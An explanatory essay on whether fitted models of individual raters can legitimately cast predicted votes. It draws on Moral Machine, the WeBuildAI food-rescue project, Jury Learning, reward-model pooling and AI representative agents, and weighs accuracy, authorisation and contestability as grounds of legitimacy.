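# Can models of individual raters legitimately vote on questions those raters never saw?

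## How a model of a person comes to cast a vote

Virtual democracy is a method for deciding many questions by vote without asking the voters each time. Each member of a group first answers a batch of practice questions, and a computer fits a separate model of preferences to each person's answers. When a real decision comes up, the computer counts the models' predictions instead of ballots. Kahng, Lee and colleagues, in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, describe the models as virtual voters, hence the name. They are interested in the method because people can hold sensible opinions on a wide range of issues but would have to find the time to vote on every new one.

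Researchers have built systems of this kind for self-driving car dilemmas, kidney exchange and the distribution of donated food, as *Generative Social Choice* (2023) mentions. The online consultation platforms Polis and Remesh already use a similar method with the public. Thousands of participants submit propositions and vote on one another's, and nobody can get through them all. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platforms fill the gaps with predictions. Polis enters the average vote on a proposition for everyone who skipped it, while Remesh also draws on patterns in how participants voted on other propositions. The platforms then use the completed table of votes to produce the opinion groups and summaries that decision-makers read.

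A rater is a person whose answers go into such a system. An individual model is a model of one rater's preferences, learned from that rater's answers. A predicted vote is the model's answer on a new case, counted as if the rater had given it.

### From a rater's answers to a predicted vote

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) sets out the three-step procedure in a form that later work adopted.

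The first step is to collect comparisons. A rater sees two options, picks the one they think is better, and repeats this a few dozen times. Each option appears as a short list of numbers, called features. For a charity that might receive a food donation, the features could be how badly its clients need food and how close it is to the donor. Someone has to choose these features before any rater answers, and the model can later take into account only what they capture.

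The second step is to fit a model to the rater's picks. In the simplest version, an option has a utility, a single number for how much the rater favours it, equal to β·x. Here x is the option's list of feature values and β (beta) is the rater's list of weights, one for each feature. The dot means: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. Since people don't answer with perfect consistency, the model adds a random disturbance to each utility, drawn from a bell curve with variance one half. Comparing two options involves two such disturbances, so the variance of the difference is one, and the probability that the rater prefers x to a rival option z comes out as

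Φ(β·(x − z))

where x − z is the difference between the two feature lists and Φ (phi) is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 in utility gives Φ(0) = 0.5, a coin toss. A gap of 1 gives about 0.84, and a gap of 2 about 0.98.

Fitting means finding the β that makes the rater's picks as probable as possible. For each past comparison, the computer takes the logarithm of Φ(β·(chosen − rejected)), adds these up, and adjusts β until the sum stops rising. Any local maximum of this sum is also the global maximum, which makes the search fast enough that Noothigattu and colleagues could run it for 1.3 million visitors to Moral Machine, a website of self-driving-car dilemmas. The size of the weights matters as well as their ratio. A rater with weights (4, 2) ranks everything as a rater with (2, 1) does, but answers more consistently.

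In the third step, a new case arrives. The computer calculates β·x for every option and every rater, uses these scores to rank the options for each rater, and applies a voting rule to the rankings to reach a decision. The raters do nothing in this step and may not know that a decision is being made.

### A worked example

Suppose three raters, A, B and C, have answered questions about where a food charity should send donations. A model fitted to each rater's answers gives weights to two features of a recipient, need and nearness, each scored from 0 to 1. A's weights are (2, 1), so need counts twice as much as nearness. B's are (1, 2) and C's are (1, 1.5). A new donation could go to P, which has high need but is far away and scores (0.9, 0.2), or to Q, which is less needy but close by and scores (0.3, 0.9).

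| Rater | Weights (need, nearness) | Utility of P | Utility of Q | Predicted vote | Probability of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.5 | P | 0.69 |
| B | (1, 2) | 1.3 | 2.1 | Q | 0.79 |
| C | (1, 1.5) | 1.2 | 1.65 | Q | 0.67 |

Q wins by two votes to one. This count ignores the odds in the last column, because each predicted vote is only the more likely of two answers. If the three raters answered independently at these odds, Q would win a live vote about 65% of the time. So even with three perfectly fitted models, the predicted result would differ from the live one in roughly a third of cases this close.

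With more than two options, the system needs a rule for combining whole rankings. The one that comes up most often in this work is the Borda count. With m options, each ranking gives m − 1 points to its top option, m − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0 for the last, and the option with the most points wins. Add a third recipient, R, which scores (0.6, 0.6). A's model now ranks P first, R second and Q third, while the models of B and C both rank Q first, R second and P third. With three options a first place earns 2 points and a second place 1:

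- Q gets 0 + 2 + 2 = 4
- R gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3
- P gets 2 + 0 + 0 = 2

Q still wins, but R finishes ahead of P, even though at least one voter ranks P first and none ranks R first. The Borda count rewards options that many people find tolerable. A rule that counted only first places would have put R last.

### New combinations and new kinds of question

The method is meant to work even if none of the three raters ever compared P with Q. The practice questions involved the same features, need and nearness, and the weights apply to any mixture of them, including mixtures that no practice question contained.

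Such predictions can still be wrong. The formula assumes that each extra bit of nearness is worth the same as the last. If a rater ignores distance until the drive passes half an hour, and then minds it a great deal, the model will misjudge some of that rater's choices, even though every practice question included distance. More comparisons would reveal this kind of error, and a more flexible formula could correct it.

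Now suppose that the donation is milk and Q's refrigerator is broken. Any of the raters might well have switched to P on hearing this, but the models' predictions cannot change, because no feature represents whether a recipient has a working refrigerator. Q's need and nearness are the same, so its feature list is still (0.3, 0.9), every utility in the table is unchanged, and Q still wins two to one.

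Adding a feature after the raters have answered doesn't solve the problem. Suppose every option gets a third number, 1 for a broken refrigerator and 0 otherwise. That number was 0 on both sides of every comparison the raters made, so a weight of −10 fits their answers exactly as well as a weight of +10. The right weight has to come from asking the raters again, from the designer's judgment, or from a guess. The refrigerator is a new kind of question because no number of the old comparisons could determine that weight.

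This problem arises in real systems. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) built individual models with people involved in a food-rescue charity, but left the final choice to a human dispatcher. A staff member explained that a dispatcher may know that someone at one recipient loves peaches and bakes pies with them, which no computer ever will. When the researchers tested their system on past donations, they removed recipients that were closed or couldn't handle the type of food before the models ranked the rest. A similar filter would deal with the broken refrigerator and may well be the sensible fix, but then the person who wrote the filter would have decided the matter without any rater's vote, predicted or real.

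Newer individual models use language models in place of a fixed list of features. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), for instance, reports on fine-tuning six off-the-shelf language models on citizens' stated policy preferences to produce software agents that could take part in decisions. Such a model can process the sentence "Q's refrigerator is broken" like any other text and return an answer, so a missing feature no longer prevents a prediction. But rater B has never answered anything about refrigerators, so the prediction must rest on what the language model has learned about people in general and whatever B's other answers suggest. It may be a good guess, but it is much harder to recognize as a guess because the model lacks the older kind's visible list of what it covers.

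### One model each, or one for everybody

Companies that train language models face a similar task on a larger scale. They ask many people to compare pairs of responses, but they also need judgments on a vast number of responses that those people will never see. The standard approach is to fit a single reward model, called a pooled reward model, to everyone's comparisons and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The formula is close to the one above, with a logistic curve in place of Φ (which gives the Bradley-Terry model) and a single scoring function in place of the raters' separate weights.

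Pooling discards the record of who gave which answer. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, points out that the standard training objective drops the annotator's index, and that the result fits an average rater who corresponds to no individual. In the food example, if pooling simply averaged the three raters' weights, the result would be about (1.33, 1.5). P would then score 1.5 and Q would score 1.75, so Q would win again and the two methods would agree on this decision. But nobody could tell from the pooled weights that A, or any other rater, would have chosen P.

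Pooling raters' answers into one reward model is also a vote of sorts. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that fitting one Bradley-Terry model to the answers of people who differ amounts to ranking the options by Borda count. Under Borda count, an option gets one point from a rater for each other option that rater places below it, and a reward model learns from the same kind of pairwise wins. The developer is therefore using a voting rule that it may never have consciously chosen. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the effects that voting theory would lead us to expect, including the smoothing away of preferences that are rare but important to the people who hold them.

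Models of individual raters can also vote on a language model's responses. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a jury of such models. The language model drafts several candidate responses, each juror's model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees. Each juror's model is again a short list of weights on features, but these features are learned in training, whereas the food charity's designers had to specify theirs. So far this is a proof of concept with simulated annotators.

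Some evidence suggests that keeping the models separate changes whose preferences prevail. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, trained one model per country on Moral Machine answers and had the models vote on a series of new dilemmas, using rules designed to give each bloc of like-minded voters its share of the decisions. Where the countries' preferences differed, the outcomes were much fairer between them than the choices of a single model trained on equal numbers of answers from every country. Each model in that experiment represented a country rather than a person, and part of the gain presumably comes from the voting rules, but those rules require separate votes, which a single pooled model doesn't produce.

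### What "legitimate" can mean

If the charity sends the milk to Q because of the count, someone who defends the decision as legitimate could mean three different things.

The defender may mean that the result matches what the raters would have chosen if asked. Kahng and colleagues use this standard when they treat the "real" election, held on the voters' true preferences, as the ideal that virtual democracy is meant to approximate. By this standard, the broken refrigerator is a serious problem, because a live vote might well have gone the other way.

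Or the defender may mean that the raters authorised the procedure, that is, they decided to let models act for them within stated limits. Lee and colleagues lean towards this when they observe that democratic governments often establish their legitimacy by seeking the consent and input of the governed. Either authorisation or matching can exist without the other. A supermarket could fit accurate models of its customers from their receipts and use them to run a virtual election that no customer had agreed to. A club could knowingly vote to be bound by models that predict its members badly.

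The defender might also mean that people can contest the result and get it corrected. Freedman argues for explicit voting largely because people can audit, debate and adjust a count they can see. Individual models have a clear advantage here. Rater A can look up the vote cast in A's name and object to it, whereas a rater whose answers went into a pooled reward model has no entry to look up. The advantage only exists if somebody shows A the record and has the power to change the outcome.

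People who disagree about predicted votes mostly disagree about which of these things is required. One position is that accurate prediction is enough, so the models' votes may settle a question if they reliably produce the result the raters would have reached. A second is that a person must authorise the model, and even a perfect prediction doesn't count as a vote until the person has agreed to let it. A third is that no model can cast a person's vote, because voting is something the person has to do. Lequeu and colleagues come close to this third position when they warn against treating inferred preferences as a substitute for genuine participation.

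## The case that accurate prediction is enough

Supporters of letting accurate models vote argue that a good prediction of each person's vote is the closest available substitute for the vote itself. They agree that asking every member of a group about every decision would be best. But nobody can hold a vote in the second before a self-driving car crashes, or on each reply a chatbot gives in a day, and the car and the chatbot will act with or without one.

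### The argument from infeasible consultation

Asking people is slow and expensive even when it goes well. Jan Leike, in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023), estimated that one fairly representative citizens' panel costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and can take weeks or months. Leike worked at OpenAI, whose staff were writing the rules for what its language models may say. He argued that a panel could help write such rules but couldn't judge every training example. Hoang (2020), in *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment*, adds that a program for moderating hate speech may have too many adjustable numbers for people to state preferences about them, a problem that more money wouldn't solve.

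Even a decision-maker with unlimited time would have no agreed ethical theory to consult. Noothigattu and colleagues adopt the view, from research on fairness, that when nobody can supply the true principles, we must use an approximation that society agrees on. They propose to find it by aggregating people's opinions on dilemmas. In a 2017 position paper, Vincent Conitzer and co-authors had raised the possibility of "letting our models of multiple people's moral values vote over the ...".

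Conitzer and his co-authors also thought the result might be morally better than any one person's judgment, because the moral mistakes peculiar to each person would cancel out when the judgments were combined. For example, if three people each judge correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be right about 78% of the time.

This is a reason to count many people, and it applies equally to live and predicted votes. It depends on the mistakes differing from person to person. If most raters care too little about people who live far away, a live vote will reflect that, and so will a perfect prediction of it. The claim also assumes that there is a right answer. Two people who weigh need against distance differently may disagree without either being mistaken, so outvoting one of them would not correct an error.

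### The Moral Machine system

Noothigattu and colleagues built a working system from the suggestion and presented it at a conference in 2018. Their data came from the Moral Machine website, which showed visitors 13 dilemmas per session. In each dilemma, a car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. The researchers had 18,254,285 such comparisons from 1,303,778 people.

They described each outcome with 23 numbers. Twenty were counts of character types, such as men, pregnant women, female doctors and dogs. The other three recorded whether the group were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and the total number of characters. They then fitted a separate list of weights to each visitor's answers using the procedure described earlier, called maximum likelihood.

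A car in an emergency has no time to consult 1.3 million models, so the researchers added a step between fitting and voting. They averaged everybody's weights in advance:

β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N

When a dilemma arises, the car calculates β̄·x for each option and chooses the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the average β̄ is the best single stand-in for the individual models in the sense that it brings the summary model's utility for every possible option as close as possible to the mean of the individual models' utilities. They meant the system as a last resort, for cases where the car can't avoid the crash and the law doesn't dictate what to do.

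### Why the common voting rules agree

The car never counts any ballots. What entitles it to skip the count is a theorem about voting rules.

The model adds a random disturbance to each utility, so a single list of weights produces a spread of rankings, some more probable than others. The theorem treats this spread as an electorate, so if a ranking has probability 0.2, then 20% of the voters hold it. Suppose option a has a higher score than option b. If we swap the two in any ranking that puts a above b and leave everything else in place, the new ranking can't be more probable than the original, because the disturbances would have to overcome a's lead. So for every ranking that puts b above a, the ranking with the two swapped is at least as common among the voters.

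Noothigattu and colleagues show that a voting rule cannot elect b and reject a in this situation if it meets three conditions: it ignores who cast which ballot, it treats all options alike, and moving an option up on some ballots never hurts that option. Suppose such a rule did elect b and reject a. If we swap a and b on each of the surplus ballots that favour a, b only moves up and a only moves down, so b must still win and a must still lose. But the new set of ballots is the old one with a and b exchanged, so a rule that treats options alike must now elect a, which is a contradiction.

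The same reasoning works for every pair of options, so the option with the highest score always wins or ties for first. This holds under the Borda count, plurality voting (which counts first places), and Copeland's rule (which counts the rivals an option beats head to head). The designers therefore don't have to choose among these rules.

Another convenient property of the summary model is that removing losing options never changes the winner under Borda or Copeland. Ordinary ballots don't guarantee this. In an example from the paper, half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. For each pair of voters, one from each half, Borda gives x 6 points and y 5, so x wins. After the losing options u and v are removed, y beats x by 3 points to 2.

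### What averaging discards

All this agreement comes from the averaging. In the original data, people want different things, so different voting rules can give different results. After averaging, the rankings vary only by noise around one set of weights, as if one person had answered on many days.

Suppose half the voters give a weight of +3 to saving passengers and the other half give it −3. The average is 0, so the decision is the same as if no voter cared whether the victims were passengers. Noothigattu and colleagues considered summarizing the voters as several lists of weights instead of one, which would preserve some of this disagreement, but their theorem wouldn't apply to such a mixture.

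Averaging also gives more power to people who answer consistently. In the food charity example, A's weights were (2, 1), B's were (1, 2) and C's were (1, 1.5), and the averaged weights favoured Q over P by 1.75 to 1.5. Suppose A had the same rankings but answered more consistently, giving weights of (6, 3). B and C still prefer Q, so Q still wins a count of the three predicted votes. But the averaged weights are now about (2.67, 2.17), which give P a score of 2.83 and Q a score of 2.75, so the donation goes to P even though everyone's rankings are the same as before.

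Keeping the models separate would avoid this, but then the choice of voting rule matters again, and accurate prediction isn't enough to make that choice. Chandak and colleagues point out that if the most popular option wins every time, a bloc of 51% that always agrees will decide everything. The other 49% would never get their way, even if a system predicted every vote perfectly.

### What fourteen answers can support

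Each Moral Machine voter answered about 14 questions on average, and the model has 23 weights to fit. With fewer answers than weights, many different sets of weights usually fit a person's answers perfectly but can predict different answers to the next dilemma. If a set of weights reproduces all 14 answers, doubling every weight makes those answers more probable, so maximum likelihood has no finite solution. The size of the fitted weights then depends on when the software stops or on a penalty the designer adds for large weights. Because large weights count for more in the average, this technical setting could affect whose preferences prevail.

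Noothigattu and colleagues tested the fitting step on artificial voters whose true weights they knew. They checked how often the learned weights led to the same winner as the true ones:

| Simulated setting | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 voters, 10 features, 5 options | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| Same, with 40 voters | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| Same as first row, with 3 options | 88.8% | 93.5% |
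| Same as first row, with 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |

The real voters gave about half as many answers as the simulated voters in the first column, and their questions involved more features than any of the simulated ones, so their individual models are probably poor. Having many voters may help, since doubling their number improved the results in the second row, and Moral Machine had over a million. But the simulation drew each voter's answers independently, so errors could easily cancel out. Kahng and colleagues later proved that the Borda count is robust to certain prediction errors, but models of real raters may well err in the same direction.

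On 3,000 test dilemmas built from the Moral Machine data, the paper's averaged model picked the expected winner 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. The researchers determined the expected winner by a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual models. The result therefore shows that averaging loses little if the individual models are right, but not whether they are right. The researchers say they don't know what the 1.3 million voters would have chosen.

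They also mention two ways to improve the models. The first is to use everyone's answers to help fit each person's model. Later work by Kim and co-authors did this by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution, which improved predictions on the Moral Machine data. However, a model of someone who answered 14 questions then depends largely on other people's answers. The second way is to ask each person more questions. In the food-rescue project, many people answered up to 100 comparisons, and their models predicted comparisons with roughly 90% accuracy.

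### Kidney patients and juries

In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are incompatible with them. Rachel Freedman and co-authors published a system in 2018 that used public opinion to choose between sets of swaps. As Noothigattu and colleagues describe it, 289 online workers compared eight simplified types of patient, and the researchers learned one weight for each type. The system first looked for the set of swaps that allowed the most transplants. If several sets tied, it chose the one whose patients had the highest total weight.

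This case involved no individual models and no vote. Noothigattu and colleagues also object to adding up the weights. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, the young patient gets nine times the weight, but that doesn't mean saving that patient is worth nine times as much. The averaged car model has a similar weakness because it also treats consistent answers as strong preferences.

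*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) returned to modelling each person, this time to filter online comments. The data contained 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. With the ratings sorted into toxic and non-toxic, the raters disagreed with one another 35.9% of the time. A standard classifier learns only the aggregated label, so its output doesn't show this disagreement.

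Jury Learning instead predicts how every rater would rate a new comment. It combines a language model's representation of the text with information about the rater, much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will like. The person building the filter then chooses the makeup of a jury, say six women and six men. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages.

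On comments absent from the training data, Jury Learning's predictions missed individual ratings by 0.61 points on average. The standard classifier missed by 0.90, and a version given only the raters' demographic groups missed by 0.81, so modeling the individual helped well beyond modeling the group. The gain was largest for Black raters, for whom the standard classifier did worst. Jury Learning reduced the error on their ratings from 1.12 to 0.65.

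For 550 comments with ten ratings each, the average of the ten predictions differed from the average of the ten real ratings by 0.27. If the individual errors were independent, the difference should be closer to 0.19 (0.61 divided by the square root of ten), which suggests that the models' errors are partly shared. Gordon and colleagues warn that their method works well when predictions are wrong about a few jurors, but less well when errors affect most of them.

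Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the original data would imply. With these juries, Jury Learning reached a different verdict from a standard classifier on 14% of comments. The researchers attribute this both to the new mix of jurors and to better predictions of what those jurors would say, which were off by 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier. They leave the choice of jurors to the builder of the classifier, not the raters, and think the builder has a responsibility to make that choice explicit. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) has since applied the jury idea to language models, with "jury-pluralistic" benchmarks that explicitly model diverse human ratings.

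### Predicting views on new statements

Cars, kidney exchanges and comment filters choose among options that somebody else supplies. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues had a language model write the options as well. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's new language model makes compromises*, the model drafts 16 possible consensus statements on a question such as whether to tax sugary drinks. A second model predicts how much each participant would like each draft, and the system picks the draft with the highest predicted welfare.

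*Generative Social Choice* presents a method for finding several statements that together represent a divided group. Participants first describe their views in their own words. A language model then predicts how well any statement would represent a particular person, and writes new statements that a chosen share of the group should rate highly. The method builds its list one statement at a time.

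If five statements are to represent 100 people, each should represent 20. The researchers prove that their process never overlooks a group that deserves a statement. That is, it never assigns 20 or more people statements that they each rate below a certain level when they would all rate some other statement at or above that level. The proof assumes that the language model predicts and writes perfectly. Experiments have to measure how close a real model comes, and the researchers expect the gap to shrink as models improve.

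A trial of the process on abortion policy used the views of 100 US residents to produce five statements. Another 100 people were then each assigned one of the statements. Of these, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is a good result on a divisive subject. However, while predictions produced the statements, it was the second group's real answers that showed they were good. The statements also only described what people thought, and nobody had to obey them.

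### Leike's simulated public

Leike's proposal would go further and simulate the discussion before the vote. Developers first collect questions of value, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about abortion. People from varied backgrounds discuss the questions with help from AI assistants, while the developers record what they say and decide. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape their views. The developers then train a language model to imitate each participant, given that participant's description. When a new question comes up, copies of the model, each given a different background, debate it and settle on an answer through a voting rule or a negotiated compromise.

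He imagined a button in ChatGPT for disputing a response. Pressing it would start a debate among a simulated panel, which the user could read or join. If the panel disagreed with ChatGPT, the case could go to human reviewers and then into training. Running such a panel looked affordable even in 2023, when by his estimate gpt-3.5-turbo was about 200 times cheaper than the fastest typist on the US minimum wage.

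Leike wanted developers to keep checking the simulation against real panels, which he considered the most meaningful and most expensive test. But parts of his proposal depart from accurate prediction. He suggested making the simulated people more willing to compromise than real ones, and admitted that this would make them less faithful. He also hoped the simulated people could eventually be smarter than the people they imitate, but noted that education tends to change people's values.

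His subtitle refers to coherent extrapolated volition, an idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky's. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it as the proposal that a very advanced AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves better. A claim about what someone would say if they were much wiser is far harder to check than a prediction of what they would say tomorrow, which can be compared with what they do say.

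The best-known projects that followed gathered views from living people. Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley?* reports that OpenAI launched a call for democratic inputs to AI. OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024) records that the company had a team working on the subject by April 2024. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a language model trained on principles from the public. The model showed less bias than a baseline model on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and mathematics.

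### Is a vote only information?

Accurate prediction is enough only if a vote matters solely for the information it gives about what each member of a group prefers. An accurate prediction of that preference would then serve as well as a ballot. Some votes are like this. A company that asks 200 customers to choose between two package designs wants to know which will sell, and the same answer from a model would be just as useful.

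We can test the premise that votes are only information by imagining a case where the information stays the same but nobody votes. Suppose a polling firm can predict every ballot in a national election, so the government cancels the election and swears in the predicted winner. If the premise is right, the citizens have lost nothing, because their ballots would have matched the predictions exactly, but it's hard to imagine the losing side agreeing.

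A defender can reply that the example relies on distrust. No real firm is that accurate, governments cheat, and our suspicion of the cancelled election may just be good sense. This is fair, and probably explains much of the reaction. But the two cases also differ when someone changes her mind. A citizen who does so outside the polling station changes her vote, while the firm's prediction, made from last month's answers, stays the same until somebody collects new ones. The defender could demand a model that keeps up with every change of mind, or a right to overrule the model. Either would be an improvement, but a right to overrule gives voters control over what is counted in their name, which goes beyond accuracy.

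Philosophers of democracy usually think that voting serves several purposes. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) identifies six values that democratic institutions serve, some of which are instrumental, meaning that they concern results. It concludes that language models can't perform some democratic functions even in principle. Accurate prediction mainly affects the instrumental values.

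Leike seems to care about the other values too. His listed drawbacks include that people wouldn't really take part in his simulated panels and that nobody would be to blame for a bad decision. If votes were only information, neither would be a drawback of an accurate system. He also says that people should always be involved in important decisions and that his proposal isn't meant to replace democratic institutions.

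His more modest argument does not depend on the premise. Technology companies now make most of these choices alone, and a decent prediction of what the public would say is better than whatever makes the most money. That is a strong argument for using predicted votes where the alternative is a few employees and a policy document. It doesn't give the result the authority of a vote, and it is weaker wherever asking people is feasible. The public can't vote on every kidney transplant, for instance, but it could vote on the rules for allocating kidneys, and one rule can cover thousands of patients. A designer who wants to use predicted votes should therefore compare them with a rule the public could actually choose, as well as with a vote on every case.

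## The case that people must authorise their models

A man who knows his sister's politics may be able to predict her ballot perfectly, but he isn't allowed to fill it in for her. If she appoints him as her proxy, as some countries permit, his vote in her name counts even if he gets her wishes wrong. People who think individual models need authorisation likewise hold that a predicted vote counts because the person helped to build the model, checked it and agreed to let it vote, and can still change or withdraw it. Accuracy matters too, since few people would appoint a model that predicts their votes badly, but it doesn't give the model authority. If they are right, the cancelled election was wrong because nobody had appointed the polling firm.

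The view leaves open how much a person must do to authorise a model. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with AI agents that act inside people's online accounts, argues that users should authorise each task explicitly, know how long the permission lasts and which actions need separate confirmation, and be able to revoke it and read a log of what the agent did. Ticking a box under a website's terms of use would fall well short of this standard, while the food-rescue project, WeBuildAI, came much closer.

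### Building the food-rescue models

412 Food Rescue is a nonprofit in Pittsburgh. When a grocery store or caterer has food that will soon expire, a dispatcher chooses an organization to receive it, such as a food pantry, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher places more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organizations ended up with 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to lighten the work and spread the food more evenly, but its staff weren't sure how much extra driving a fairer distribution was worth. Lee and colleagues spent a year working on that question with the people involved.

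They began with 23 participants: the three staff members who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteer drivers and six people from donor organizations. All but one were white. Fifteen finished every session, while the other eight dropped out when their schedules or jobs changed.

In the first session, a computer showed each participant pairs of imaginary recipients and asked which should get a donation. Eight factors described each case, covering travel time, the number of people the recipient served, how poor its clients' neighborhood was, how easily people there could get fresh food, what the recipient had received lately, and the type of food on offer. Participants answered 40 to 50 of these questions in an hour while thinking aloud, and the researchers fitted a list of weights to each person's choices.

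In the second session, participants wrote a rival model by hand. They gave points to each factor, tried the scores on three to five comparisons and adjusted them. Writing the model changed some participants' minds. One volunteer, who had favored large organizations in some comparisons and small ones in others, decided that size shouldn't count at all. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons so that the learned model could reflect their current thinking.

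Before the third session, each participant answered 50 new comparisons. A researcher then showed them graphs of both models, labeled only "Model X" and "Model Y", and went through every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's answer. The participant learned which model was which only after choosing one.

### Which model people chose

Ten of the fifteen people chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. For the fourteen people with complete results, the learned models matched 83% of the new answers on average and the handwritten rules matched 78%. The learned models also varied more in accuracy. Half of them matched at least 90% of the answers, but one matched only 56%, not much better than chance.

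One manager of a shelter and food pantry chose his handwritten rules over a learned model, even though the rules matched 76% of his answers and the model matched 90%. He didn't trust his own quick choices and thought a policy should come from principles rather than from one case after another. He picked the wrong model if accurate prediction is all that matters, but if authorisation matters, the choice was his to make, and he had a good reason for it.

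Comparing recipients made one staff member think about daily operations, especially travel time, while writing rules made her think about poverty and income. She eventually chose the model learned from her comparisons because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. The accuracy test couldn't have settled the choice for her, since it consisted of more comparisons, which again drew her attention to practical concerns. Both models came from her own answers, and somebody had to decide which should represent her.

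### Dividing up the votes

The system combines the models' rankings by Borda count. Lee and colleagues asked participants whether everyone's model should count equally. All but one thought that the weight should depend on a person's role. Thirteen of fifteen gave the staff the most, because they knew the whole operation. Nearly everyone gave the donors the least, including the donors themselves, who have no part in the process once the food leaves their doors. The researchers averaged these opinions and split each group's share evenly among its members:

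| Group | Models | Votes out of 100 | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organizations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

One staff member's model therefore counts for about eight times as much as one donor's.

The participants knew much less about this part of the system than about their own models. They liked that the Borda count gives every recipient a score, but three of them had trouble thinking of any alternative, so those three accepted the voting rule more than they chose it.

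The people who eat the food had no models and no votes. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually don't know where their food comes from, that the charity had no contact details for them, and that staff at the recipient organisations could speak for their interests. Lee and colleagues planned to include clients later. A pantry manager may well know what his clients need, but the clients didn't appoint him. Even if every participant had authorised a model to vote for them, that couldn't have given the participants a right to decide for people outside the group.

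The second gap was that the algorithm the researchers tested used all 23 models, although eight belonged to people who had left before the session in which the others examined their models and chose between them. Nobody had approved those eight models. Their average accuracy was 82% on answers held back from the fitting, which would satisfy someone who cares only about accuracy. No harm resulted, because the test used past donations.

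The dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients, with their Borda scores and the average rank each group's models gave them, and still makes the final choice. Almost all the participants were glad that a person would decide.

### Fairness, as participants saw it and as simulated

In interviews, every participant said that the charity's concern for fairness and its openness to different groups made both the algorithm and the organization seem fairer. Eight also felt more sympathy for the charity, some because they had learned how hard the choices were. One volunteer who had doubted that an algorithm could be useful at all came to trust it "wholeheartedly" after seeing how the models performed.

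Seeing other people's models had mixed effects. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but discovered that many didn't. Another volunteer learned that the staff's models gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair, but she trusted the charity less. She also couldn't tell whether the others had put as much effort into their models as she had.

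The participants had chosen to join the study, earned $10 an hour and were talking to the researchers who had built the system, so some of their praise may be politeness. The volunteer's loss of trust is harder to explain as politeness. It suggests that she had learned something real about how the charity worked, which she would never have learned from a system that kept its models hidden.

The researchers then ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018, with no dispatcher to overrule it, and compared the results with what the dispatchers had actually done:

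| | Dispatchers | Combined models |
|---|---|---|
| Donations to the median recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the bottom half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Inequality (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate where food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

On the Gini index, 0 means that every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 means that one recipient gets them all. Picking recipients at random gave an index of 32, so an even spread is easy to achieve. The models also sent food to poorer neighborhoods without longer drives, which is more impressive. But a formula written by the researchers, using the same eight factors, might have done equally well. The simulation is evidence that the participants' models produced a sensible policy, but it doesn't show whether the participants'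 approval of those models contributed to that result.

### Representatives that people can correct

The food-rescue participants approved their models once, after months of work. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where users can at any time correct the AI agents that represent them. An agent interviews the user and keeps notes on her views. It then joins online discussions in her place, on a schedule she sets, whenever its notes appear to cover the topic. In each discussion, the agent writes an opinion on her behalf and ranks proposed consensus statements, which agents have also written. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements two at a time, picks the winner. The user may not know that the discussion is taking place.

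Afterwards she can edit the notes, the opinion or the ranking, or withdraw the opinion, and the site recalculates the result. A weekly email also shows her the recent action that a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent her.

By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 discussions and collected 2,404 opinions. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only 8 had revised an opinion.

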